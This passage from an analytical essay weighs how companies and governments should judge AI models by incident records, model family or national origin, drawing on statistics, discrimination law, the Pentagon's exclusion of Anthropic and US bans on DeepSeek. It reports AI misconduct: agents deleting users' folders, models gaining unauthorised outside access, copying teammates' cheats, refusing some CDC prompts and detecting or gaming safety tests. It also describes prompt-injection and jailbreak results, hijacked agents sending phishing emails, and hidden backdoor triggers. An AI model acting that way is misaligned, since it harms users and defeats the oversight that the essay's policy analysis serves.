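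Comparing two models by their incidents is harder still. Suppose two models do equal amounts of work, and one has had a single incident while the other has had none. Even if they were equally risky, one of them had to have the incident, so the difference is no evidence that their rates differ by much. If two equally risky models had five incidents between them, all five would fall on the same model about one time in 16. With six incidents, that chance drops below the conventional 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

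So the deleted folder of customer files gives the company almost no statistical reason to single out one of its three models. But that one incident could be enough of a causal reason if an investigation found that the model had misread a common command in a way the other two reliably avoid. Near misses and smaller violations happen more often, so the company can compare their rates sooner, provided it logs them equally carefully for all three models.

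### Copies of a model are not independent trials

The rule of three makes most AI records look more reassuring than they are, because 10,000 sessions of one model version all run on the same weights. They are more like 10,000 days of work by one employee than one day of work by 10,000 employees. If a combination of instructions and permissions leads one copy to delete a user's personal folder, other copies will tend to do the same. If that combination never came up in the 10,000 sessions, a clean record is very little evidence of how the model would handle it. When it does come up, perhaps because a popular tool has changed, many copies may fail in the same week.

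Incidents at Anthropic show this kind of clustering. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, including one that the company's first scan missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. All four came from tests built by the same partner, in which a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet while its instructions described a simulation. Dividing four by 481 million gives a tiny rate, but that rate is little help in predicting what Claude does in that situation.

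The same problem affects the prompt-injection results. If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would put the upper bound on the success rate at about 0.4 percent. But Trajectory Labs ran each of its 72 attacks ten times. If an attack that fails once always fails, there were only 72 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 4 percent. For cases in between, statisticians divide the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of repeats and *ρ* measures how alike the repeats are. With ten repeats and a *ρ* of 0.5, the 720 attempts count as about 131 independent ones, which gives a bound of 2.3 percent. The actual *ρ* can't be estimated from these results because every attempt failed.

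Clustering also weakens the comparison with OpenAI. The 42 successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Auto-review could have come from as few as five of the 72 scenarios, and a difference of five scenarios to none could be due to chance. The comparison without automatic review is much more reliable, because the 137 successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol must have come from at least 14 scenarios.

These bounds apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Less than three weeks after Anthropic published its results, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) described a new attack by security researcher Johann Rehberger, who claims it works 80 percent of the time. Trajectory Labs never tried this attack, so it doesn't refute the earlier result of zero. But real attackers keep looking until they find a method that works, rather than picking one at random from a test set, and they can then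 use it on every copy of the model.

Vaid's experiments give another reason for caution, because agents that share files can change one another's behaviour. Agents working in a shared repository might stay honest for a thousand sessions, until one cheat is accepted.

### Was the model well behaved or just not capable enough?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) cites experience with the company's earlier models as one reason to think severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in its newer ones. (A model is misaligned if it doesn't reliably act as its developers intend.) The other evidence includes Anthropic's training methods and direct tests of the new models. The report also lists as a limitation that models' capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as the models grow.

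METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed the section on misalignment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well.

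They thought the report's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If the monitoring might miss bad behaviour, finding little of it is only weak evidence that the model is well aligned.

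The review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. The reviewers were also studying catastrophic risk, and a model's limited ability protects better against catastrophe than against deleted files, because any agent with write access can delete a folder.

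Still, their reasoning matters for anyone who wants to reward a clean record with lighter checks. If a model has done no harm because it wasn't capable of it, each more capable version is more likely to do harm, even if its alignment stays the same. A company can ask a simpler question about its own agents, which is whether they have had the chance to do harm. A model that has drafted emails for six months without an incident has earned some trust with emails, but it has no record with databases if it has never had access to one.

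## Is singling out a model a form of discrimination?

A company that requires approval for one model's deletions but not another's does not legally discriminate against the model, because discrimination law in the US and the EU protects people. But judges have decided for decades when people may judge an individual by a group's average, and some of their reasons also apply to models. Singling out a model can also harm people and companies that have rights, especially its developer.

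### Unequal treatment and unequal effects

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral rule that burdens one protected group more than others without sufficient justification.

The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company, had kept Black workers at a North Carolina plant in the lowest-paid department. After the Civil Rights Act made this illegal in 1965, the company let workers transfer if they had a high-school diploma or passed two general aptitude tests. In the state, 34 percent of white men had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. White workers hired before the requirement were doing the better-paid jobs well without diplomas. The Court ruled unanimously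 that an employer can't use a requirement that disproportionately excludes Black workers, whatever its intentions, unless the requirement relates to the job.

Congress wrote a version of this test into law in 1991. If workers show that a practice falls more heavily on a protected group, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The workers can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

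The rule requiring extra review after two serious incidents has a weakness similar to that of Duke Power's diploma requirement, because it falls hardest on whichever model does the most work. No court would hear a complaint from the model, but the company should still ask the questions an employer would have to answer. Does the number of incidents predict harm in this agent's job? Would another measure, such as incidents per thousand sessions of the same version, predict it better and delay fewer harmless tasks?

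Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the law on disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to give such cases low priority and to start repealing the regulations behind them. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff that by the end of September they should close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. But a president can't repeal a statute, so workers themselves can still bring these claims against employers.

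### When an accurate average isn't good enough

Los Angeles's water and power department made female employees pay 14.84 percent more into its pension fund than male employees, because women live longer on average and so collect more pension. In Los Angeles v. Manhart (1978), the Supreme Court ruled this illegal. Many of those women would die younger than the average man, after paying for years of pension they would never collect. The Civil Rights Act protects individuals, so a true statement about women as a group did not justify charging each woman more.

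The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in its 2011 Test-Achats ruling. An EU directive required insurers to charge men and women the same, but let countries make exceptions where accurate statistics showed a difference in risk. The court struck down the exception, effective December 2012. The reasoning was narrower than in Manhart. The directive aimed for equal premiums, and an exception with no end date could have kept that aim from ever being met.

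Neither court said the averages were wrong. In Manhart, the Supreme Court also accepted that lower-risk people subsidise higher-risk people whenever an insurer groups them together. Something similar happens when a company checks all its models to catch one model's mistakes.

The pension fund had a better excuse for relying on an average than a company choosing among models usually does, because nobody could have found out in advance which women would live longest. A company can run a new model version through a thousand test deletions before giving it access to a live database. If the test is practical, the company has little reason to rely on the average of the developer's earlier models.

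In Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that courts cannot require more evidence of discrimination from members of a majority group than from others. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman who worked for Ohio's youth prison service, said she had lost a promotion and then her job to gay colleagues. Lower courts had required her, as a member of a majority group, to show additional "background circumstances" suggesting that her employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority.

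Applying the same standard of evidence to every model makes sense. If a company restricts a newcomer's model after one incident but waits for five before restricting its favourite supplier's, its records will make the favoured model look safer than it is. Models held to the same standard can still be monitored differently, because one may fail it while another passes.

### When police act on group suspicion

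Police stops are a closer parallel to monitoring than pensions are, because officers decide whom to check before they know who has done anything wrong. In United States v. Brignoni-Ponce (1975), Border Patrol officers stopped a car in southern California only because the three people in it looked Mexican. The Supreme Court held that officers on patrol need specific facts that give them reason to suspect a particular car before they stop it. Apparent Mexican ancestry could count as one factor near the border, but it couldn't justify a stop on its own.

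The following year, in United States v. Martinez-Fuerte, the Court allowed the Border Patrol to stop every car at a fixed checkpoint without any suspicion. It reasoned in part that a checkpoint leaves individual officers less room to harass people. But the Court also let officers send some drivers for further questioning largely because of their apparent ancestry, so drivers were not treated equally after the first stop.

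In July 2025, a federal judge in Los Angeles barred immigration agents from stopping people solely because of their apparent ethnicity, speaking Spanish or accented English, their type of work, their presence at a place such as a car wash, or any combination of these. In September, in Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo, the Supreme Court suspended her order while the government appealed. The majority gave no reasons and did not make a final ruling on whether the stops were legal.

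Justice Kavanaugh, who voted to suspend it, wrote separately that ethnicity could count toward reasonable suspicion alongside other factors. He noted that about a tenth of people in the Los Angeles area were in the country illegally. Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, objected that the four factors together still describe a great many people who have done nothing wrong.

Her objection is a useful warning about combining weak signals. "Made by the same developer, from the same family, also used for coding" may describe millions of harmless sessions, even though it sounds more specific than "made by the same developer". Still, a company needs much less evidence to monitor an agent than police should need to stop a person. A stop can frighten and humiliate someone, while an extra check mostly takes reviewers' time and delays the work.

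### What does it mean to treat someone as an individual?

Frederick Schauer, a legal philosopher, defended generalisations in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). He mainly argues that everyone who predicts behaviour generalises, including people who think they are judging individuals. An airline that retires every pilot at 60 generalises from age. An airline that tests each pilot's reflexes also generalises, because it relies on how people who did badly on such tests have performed to predict how a pilot will perform on a real flight. For Schauer, a generalisation can be sound even if it has many exceptions, as long as the trait it relies on makes the outcome more likely.

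Schauer didn't conclude that people should use every predictive trait. It can be wise to forbid officials to use race even where it has some predictive value, because they tend to give it more weight than the evidence supports. He also thought that equality sometimes requires treating different cases alike. Defenders of uniform oversight can therefore make their case while admitting that some models are safer than others.

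Benjamin Eidelson, in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), accepts that nobody can avoid generalising but thinks people are owed more than accuracy. On his account, treating someone as an individual means respecting her as someone who shapes her own life. This requires giving reasonable weight to her past choices, where they are relevant and the evidence is reasonably available, and not assuming that she can't choose differently from other people like her. An employer worried that young workers quit could look at the statistics, but it should also consider that a young applicant stayed in her last job for eight years.

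The two accounts often lead to the same recommendation. The employer who ignores those eight years makes a worse prediction, which Schauer would criticise, and also fails to respect the applicant, which matters more to Eidelson. The accounts differ when looking at the individual takes a lot of effort and improves the prediction only slightly. Schauer can then accept a general rule if its mistakes are tolerable. For Eidelson, the employer still has a reason to look at the individual, because the applicant has a claim to have her choices considered.

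### Which of these reasons apply to models?

Eidelson's reason doesn't easily apply to AI models, because a model version's character comes from its developer's training rather than from years of its own choices. Some philosophers think AI models might have interests, but even then, showing that an approval prompt insults a model would take a further argument. Laws against race and sex discrimination also respond to generations of exclusion, including from good jobs, and AI models have no such history.

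Schauer's worry about overuse does apply to AI models. A manager who has just lost a folder because of one model will probably give that model's name too much weight, particularly if the model is in the news. A company can guard against this by deciding before any incident what evidence it will act on.

Judging a model version by its own record is like judging a person by their conduct rather than their group membership. In one respect, a record is an even better guide for models, because copies of a version share the same weights. If one copy deletes the wrong folder, a company that counts this against the other copies is predicting what the same model will do when run again, not blaming them for a relative's act. A person can also regret a mistake and change, whereas a fixed version stays the same until the developer alters or replaces it.

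The comparison is also weaker because people can usually tell what a person did from what his employer's equipment did, whereas an agent's mistake can depend on permissions the user chose, as OpenAI's explanation of its July deletions showed. Part of an agent's record therefore reflects how it was deployed.

Suspecting a model because of its family or developer is closer to judging people by group membership. The AI Security Institute's findings about Mythos 5 are evidence of how Mythos 5 behaves in security work. A company that uses them to restrict Claude Opus 5.5, the model that never cheated in Vaid's experiments, is generalising from one model to another. Unlike a person's ancestry, though, a shared developer can directly cause shared behaviour, because two models may have the same training data and methods. A judgement based on a shared developer is still an inference from other models,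 and a test of the new model can overturn it.

If models are compared to people, the August release of GPT-5.6 Sol is somewhere between the same person as the July release and a new one. How much the July release's record should count in judging the August release depends on what the developer changed, which customers often don't know.

### Who has something to lose?

Singling out a model can harm its developer. A restriction can cost the developer sales, and a public label can damage its reputation even with customers the restriction doesn't cover. But private customers have wide freedom to choose what they buy. If the company with three models stops buying one of them after the deletion, the developer would normally have a legal case only if the decision broke a contract or involved an unlawful agreement with competitors.

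Users can have stronger claims, because discrimination law protects them directly. Suppose a blind employee relies on the one agent that works well with her screen reader, and her employer then requires a manager's approval for everything that agent does. The rule burdens her even though it is about a model, and disability law may require her employer to find an alternative. The US directive of June 2026 on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable also treated people differently, by shutting out non-citizens.

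### What the Pentagon did to Anthropic

A government has less freedom than a private customer to exclude a supplier. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in 2026 has become the main test of how far that freedom extends.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop those two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

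On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his Department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it, including activity unrelated to the military. In early March the Department formally excluded Anthropic under two laws. By September, Anthropic was still the only American company to receive this designation, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

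The Department's case rested on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave the California court evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Department has deployed it, and the government offered nothing to contradict this. The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future version. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

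Claude's own track record therefore played almost no part. The government mentioned in its briefs that Claude had refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The Department treated Anthropic differently because it distrusted the company, so the rule was based on the developer.

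### Three limits on singling out a company

The constitutional guarantee of equal protection is one possible limit on singling out a model. It usually concerns groups but can also protect a "class of one". In Village of Willowbrook v. Olech (2000), Grace Olech asked her village to connect her home to the water supply. The village demanded a 33-foot strip of her land for access, although it had asked her neighbours for only 15 feet. Olech said officials were punishing her for an earlier lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that a person can sue if the government intentionally treats her differently from others in a similar position without a rational basis.

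Anthropic could point to the government's concession about Claude to show that it was in a similar position to its rivals. But the Department could reply that Anthropic had refused a contract term that other suppliers would accept, which is probably a rational basis for not buying from it. That reply would be a much weaker defence of Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled out class-of-one claims by public employees because employment decisions involve so much discretion, and some lower courts have extended this to government contractors. None of Anthropic's five claims in California was a class-of-one claim. Its claim that the government had retaliated against it for its speech gave it a more direct way to challenge the Department's motives.

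The Constitution also forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named person or group without a trial. Kaspersky, a Russian cybersecurity firm, sued on this ground after Congress barred federal agencies from using its products. In Kaspersky Lab v. Department of Homeland Security (2018), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the company. A law that names a company is a bill of attainder only if it also punishes the company, so the judges asked whether the burden resembled a traditional punishment, whether it reasonably served some other purpose, and whether Congress had meant to punish. They concluded that Congress was protecting government computers from Russian intrusion and didn't have to choose the least burdensome way to do it.

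The ban on bills of attainder applies to legislatures, so it fits Hegseth's orders poorly. It would matter if Congress named Anthropic in a statute. Under Kaspersky, a law that only stopped agencies from using Claude would have a good chance of surviving if Congress had evidence of a security risk. A law that barred contractors from all dealings with Anthropic would look more like punishment, since it would cover business that poses no risk to government systems.

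The limit that mattered most in California was the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. An agency acts arbitrarily if, for example, it ignores an important part of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. A court can uphold a poor decision, but the agency has to give its real reasons and connect them to the facts.

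### Why two courts disagreed

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond and acted arbitrarily. The Department prepared its justification only after Hegseth had announced the result. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage. The law also required the Department to consider less intrusive measures, and Lin found no sign in the record that it had.

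Of the judge's rulings, the one on fair procedure is the most useful to anyone who restricts a model. If the Department had shown Anthropic its concerns first, Anthropic could have corrected the mistake about remote access before the designation. The Constitution doesn't require private companies to give this kind of notice, but asking a developer to explain an incident before restricting its model takes little effort.

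On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the Department's other designation, which was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The law in Lin's case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

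The majority replied to the point about remote access that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Department can't keep using old versions forever. This is a serious argument, because a clean record for today's Claude doesn't guarantee one for the next version. Lin answered that the Department and its contractors test every new version before using it, on tasks like those they plan to use it for, and that the Department decides when to switch. Tests can miss behaviour, especially if a developer wants to hide it. But that is true of any developer, so the case for excluding only Anthropic depends on evidence about Anthropic's intentions.

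The Department relied on Anthropic's open refusal of a contract term and on an executive's question to a contractor about how the military had used Claude in one operation. This was thin evidence of a risk of secret sabotage, but stronger evidence that Claude might lawfully but inconveniently decline some military work. The majority took a wider view of the risk that included such refusals. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

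The courts also disagreed about speech and procedure. The D.C. Circuit held that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. It also accepted that the Department could hear Anthropic's objections afterwards because it needed to act quickly.

Even if the Department had good reason to stop using Claude, it could have taken a narrower step. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that the government could simply decline to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). A commentary in Just Security argues that courts should ask whether a sanction fits the stated risk, and that a government-wide ban and a blacklist went well beyond it. The D.C. Circuit majority was more sympathetic to what it called "a clean break", which spared the Department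 from examining every contractor's use of Claude. The three-model company could make the same argument for dropping a model, but it would lose all the model's safe work along with the risky deletions.

Neither case is over. The government's appeal in California was still open in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.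 Until a court changes the result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic.

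## When is it reasonable to judge a new model by its family or origin?

A new model version has almost no track record, so a company has to judge it by a few tests and by what it knows about related models. Employers do the same when they judge an applicant by a test score and by how similar applicants have performed. Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means judging an individual partly by its group's average because information about the individual is imperfect.

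### How much should the family's average count?

Edmund Phelps set out the basic model in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972). In simplified form, an employer who wants the most accurate prediction should combine the applicant's own result with the group's average:

estimate = γ × own test result + (1 − γ) × group average

The weight γ (gamma) is the test's reliability, which ranges from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no measurement error).

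Suppose a developer's earlier models averaged 4 incidents per 1,000 tasks, and tests of the new version found 1 per 1,000. The best estimate for the new version is a weighted average of the two rates, where γ is the weight on the new version's tests. If γ is 0.25, the estimate is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 4, or 3.25 incidents per 1,000 tasks. If γ is 0.9, the estimate is 1.3. Better testing raises γ, so the earlier models' record affects the estimate less.

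The amount of testing needed depends on how much the family's members differ. γ is the variance of the true incident rates within the family, divided by that variance plus the variance of the test's errors. If the true rates have a standard deviation of about 1.15 per 1,000 tasks and incidents are independent, the family's average is as informative as 3,000 tasks of testing. A 1,000-task test then has a γ of 0.25, and reaching 0.9 takes 27,000 tasks. If the standard deviation is 4, the family's average is only as informative as 250 tasks, and the 1,000-task test has a γ of 0.8.

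Behaviour varies a lot within some model families. Claude Opus 4.7 often copied its teammates' cheats in the study that Vaid cites, while Claude Opus 5.5 never did in Vaid's own experiments. For that behaviour, even a short test of a new Claude model would probably be more useful than an average of the older models' results.

Phelps also considered groups that have the same average but are tested less reliably in one case than in the other. Suppose two developers both average 4 incidents, and each has a new version that scores 1. If the company's test has a γ of 0.9 for the familiar developer and 0.25 for the unfamiliar one, the company will estimate 1.3 incidents for the familiar developer's version and 3.25 for the other. If both versions had scored 8, the estimates would be 7.6 and 5, so the unfamiliar model would look safer. Poor testing makes both good and bad models harder to identify,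 and the obvious remedy is to test the unfamiliar developer's models more thoroughly.

### A bad reputation can make itself true

Phelps took the difference between groups as given. Kenneth Arrow, in work published around the same time, showed that employers' beliefs could create the difference. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, developed this idea into a model that works roughly as follows:

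1. Workers decide whether to pay for training before they apply for a job.
2. The employer can't see who has trained, only an imperfect test result.
3. If the employer expects few members of a group to have trained, it demands a higher score from that group.
4. Trained members of the group now often fall short, so training pays less and fewer of them bother.
5. The employer finds that few members of the group have trained, as it expected.

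An employer can end up trusting only one of two groups with the same abilities, and only that group ends up trained. The employer's low opinion of the other group is then accurate, but only because that opinion discouraged the group's training.

The same could happen to a developer that customers have labelled unsafe. Suppose lighter checks would bring the developer $10 million in extra profit, and making its model safe costs $4 million. Customers grant lighter checks to any model that passes their test, and a careful model is more likely to pass than a careless one. The gain from safety work is $10 million multiplied by the difference between the two chances of passing:

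| Customers' standard | Careful model passes | Careless model passes | Expected gain from safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 90% | $0.9 million |
| Moderate | 90% | 30% | $6 million |
| Very high | 20% | 2% | $1.8 million |

The safety work is worth its cost to the developer only under a moderate standard. A label would therefore encourage the developer to invest if customers responded by raising a low standard to a moderate one, but the developer would stop investing if they raised a moderate standard to a very high one. If customers refuse to relax their checks regardless of test results, the gain from this source is zero.

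But developers are in a better position than the workers in Coate and Loury's model. A single worker can't change a group's reputation, so each worker has little reason to try. A developer trains every model in its family and benefits from any improvement in the family's reputation. It also has other reasons to make its models safe, including legal liability and its own use of them. The trap seems most likely when a label drives away cautious customers and leaves the developer with those who care mainly about price.

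Judging models by country creates the same problem the workers faced. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek are separate Chinese developers, and if customers treat all Chinese models alike, Moonshot gains little from being more careful than DeepSeek.

Leniency alone may not help a distrusted developer. Coate and Loury proved that affirmative action can leave employers correctly believing that two groups are unequally productive, even if the groups started out equal. The low standard in the table shows one way this can happen, since a careless model passes almost as often as a careful one. *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab* (Dianat, Echenique and Yariv, 2021) reports laboratory experiments in which firms received a subsidy for hiring workers from a group that faced discrimination. The subsidies practically ended the discrimination, but few of the benefits remained after the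 subsidies stopped. These were simple hiring games, so they are only loosely relevant to software companies. Still, a distrusted developer would probably gain more from a demanding test it can pass than from a temporary exemption.

### Is the belief about the family accurate?

So far we have assumed that the company knows the family's true average, but a manager may be mistaken about it. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, point out that economists usually trace discrimination either to dislike of a group or to accurate beliefs about it. In their review of empirical research from 1990 to 2018, fewer than 7 percent of papers considered inaccurate beliefs. A researcher who overlooks such beliefs can easily mistake an honest error for dislike or for a sound statistical judgement.

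Quartz reported a harsher criticism from the economist William Spriggs, who argued that the whole concept of statistical discrimination lets racism into economics by treating bigoted beliefs as if they came from observing real differences. Companies choosing models should at least recognize that calling a belief "statistical" doesn't mean anyone has checked the statistics.

Better tests also limit the damage from false beliefs about a family. Suppose the manager believes the family averages 8 incidents per 1,000 tasks when the true figure is 4, and the new version again scores 1. If γ is 0.25, she will estimate 6.25 incidents instead of 3.25, and may demand approvals that the evidence doesn't justify. If γ is 0.9, she will estimate 1.7 instead of 1.3, which probably wouldn't change her decision.

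She may have got the figure of 8 from a news story, from a version the developer has since replaced, or from records that unequal monitoring has distorted. If she writes the figure down before the company tests the model, her colleagues can compare it with the logs. If she still wants the restriction after seeing that the figure is wrong, the incident rate probably wasn't her reason for it.

### Bans on DeepSeek

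Governments have also restricted some models partly because of their country of origin. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made public an order telling civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. It issued the order under the same 2018 law that the D.C. Circuit considered in Anthropic's case. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the order also covers other firms' products developed using DeepSeek, but agencies can request exceptions. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) explains that private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek. South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025.

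KSL's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* quotes several reasons DHS gave. DHS said that using DeepSeek might send sensitive data to China and give it "actionable intelligence" on Americans or government agencies, and that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

The concern about data is strongest for DeepSeek's own online service, where users' prompts go to the company. It is much weaker when an agency runs the model on its own servers, which is possible because DeepSeek's models are open-weight (anyone can download and run them). The concern about malware applies in both cases, but DHS said only that the models might contain it.

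### What happened when the government tested Chinese models

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than agents on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models.

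CAISI's superiors wanted American models to win. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as a contest between American AI and "adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. But a difference as large as 94 to 8 percent is hard to attribute to political framing, and anyone can download R1-0528 to run similar tests. The result is a good reason not to give R1-0528 access to passwords. It doesn't support Lutnick's conclusion about foreign AI in general, because CAISI tested models from only one foreign company.

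CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how misleading that generalisation could be. GLM-5.2 comes from another Chinese developer and was released in June 2026. CAISI picked the best attacks for each model from a collection of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and none of them ever hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to invent attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 held out against these attacks longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US models.

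GLM-5.2's results on refusals were also mixed. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused any of CAISI's ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. A customer who started with a low opinion of Chinese models would have been too pessimistic about how it handled the public hijacking attacks and roughly right about biology.

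Part of the remaining gap may come from the test setup more than from GLM-5.2's Chinese origin. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' extra safeguards switched on, such as classifiers for dangerous subjects, while GLM-5.2 ran without any. The comparison is fair for a customer who downloads GLM-5.2 and adds no safeguards, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the model or its origin. People can also remove the refusals from any open-weight model, wherever it was made.

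American models also differ a great deal from one another. Grouping them by country would have hidden the wide gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's models in the Trajectory Labs test.

A rule based on capability would subject American models to closer checks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models, which the testers ran with some safeguards off. However, Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, so a rule that also considered refusals might treat it differently.

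### Does origin matter in ways that tests can't reveal?

People who favour origin-based rules can accept all these results and still consider them irrelevant. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. The committees warn that the models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect, and that their developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". They compare the models to Huawei's cheap network equipment, which spread across the US even after a congressional warning in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace such equipment.

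Judging a model by its origin is most reasonable when the concern is deliberate sabotage. Suppose a developer trains a model to behave normally unless a prompt contains a particular ten-digit number. A tester who tries a million different numbers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the right one. Phelps's formula doesn't help here, because it assumes a test's errors are random, and this developer has designed the model to pass. More tests of the same kind would hardly change the estimated risk of sabotage. The customer has to ask who could have planted such a trigger and what they would gain from it, and the developer's country is relevant to both questions. If the model is a hosted service, the customer also has to know which government can demand the data, which no test of the model's behaviour can show.

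CAISI's late 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking is a smaller example of behaviour that a narrow test would miss. The model agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7 percent in English. An American company that tested it only in English would have underestimated the censorship. But CAISI found the difference by testing in other languages, so the example shows the value of broader tests more than the limits of testing.

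Hidden triggers are possible in American models as well. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, and may then behave better than usual. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost never detecting tests to nearly matching American ones within a few months, so good test results from both countries deserve some distrust. The case for treating Chinese models differently therefore has to rest on the motives and legal powers of the Chinese state. How much weight those deserve depends on the job. They matter a great deal for a defence ministry, but much less for a shop that uses a model to write product descriptions.

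Some of the committees' evidence concerns a different problem, which is attackers using DeepSeek models. The committees describe breaches at several South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Removing DeepSeek from the banks' own computers would not have protected them.

Labels of origin are also hard to apply. An American firm can download a Chinese model, train it further and sell it under a new name. Townsend (2026) reports in *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* that Cisco found country-of-origin labels can hide the models a product was built on and the behaviour it inherited from them. Cisco sells security products and benefits from concern about this, but the House committees describe the same problem. To obey the DHS order in full, agencies will have to find out which of their suppliers' products contain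 DeepSeek.

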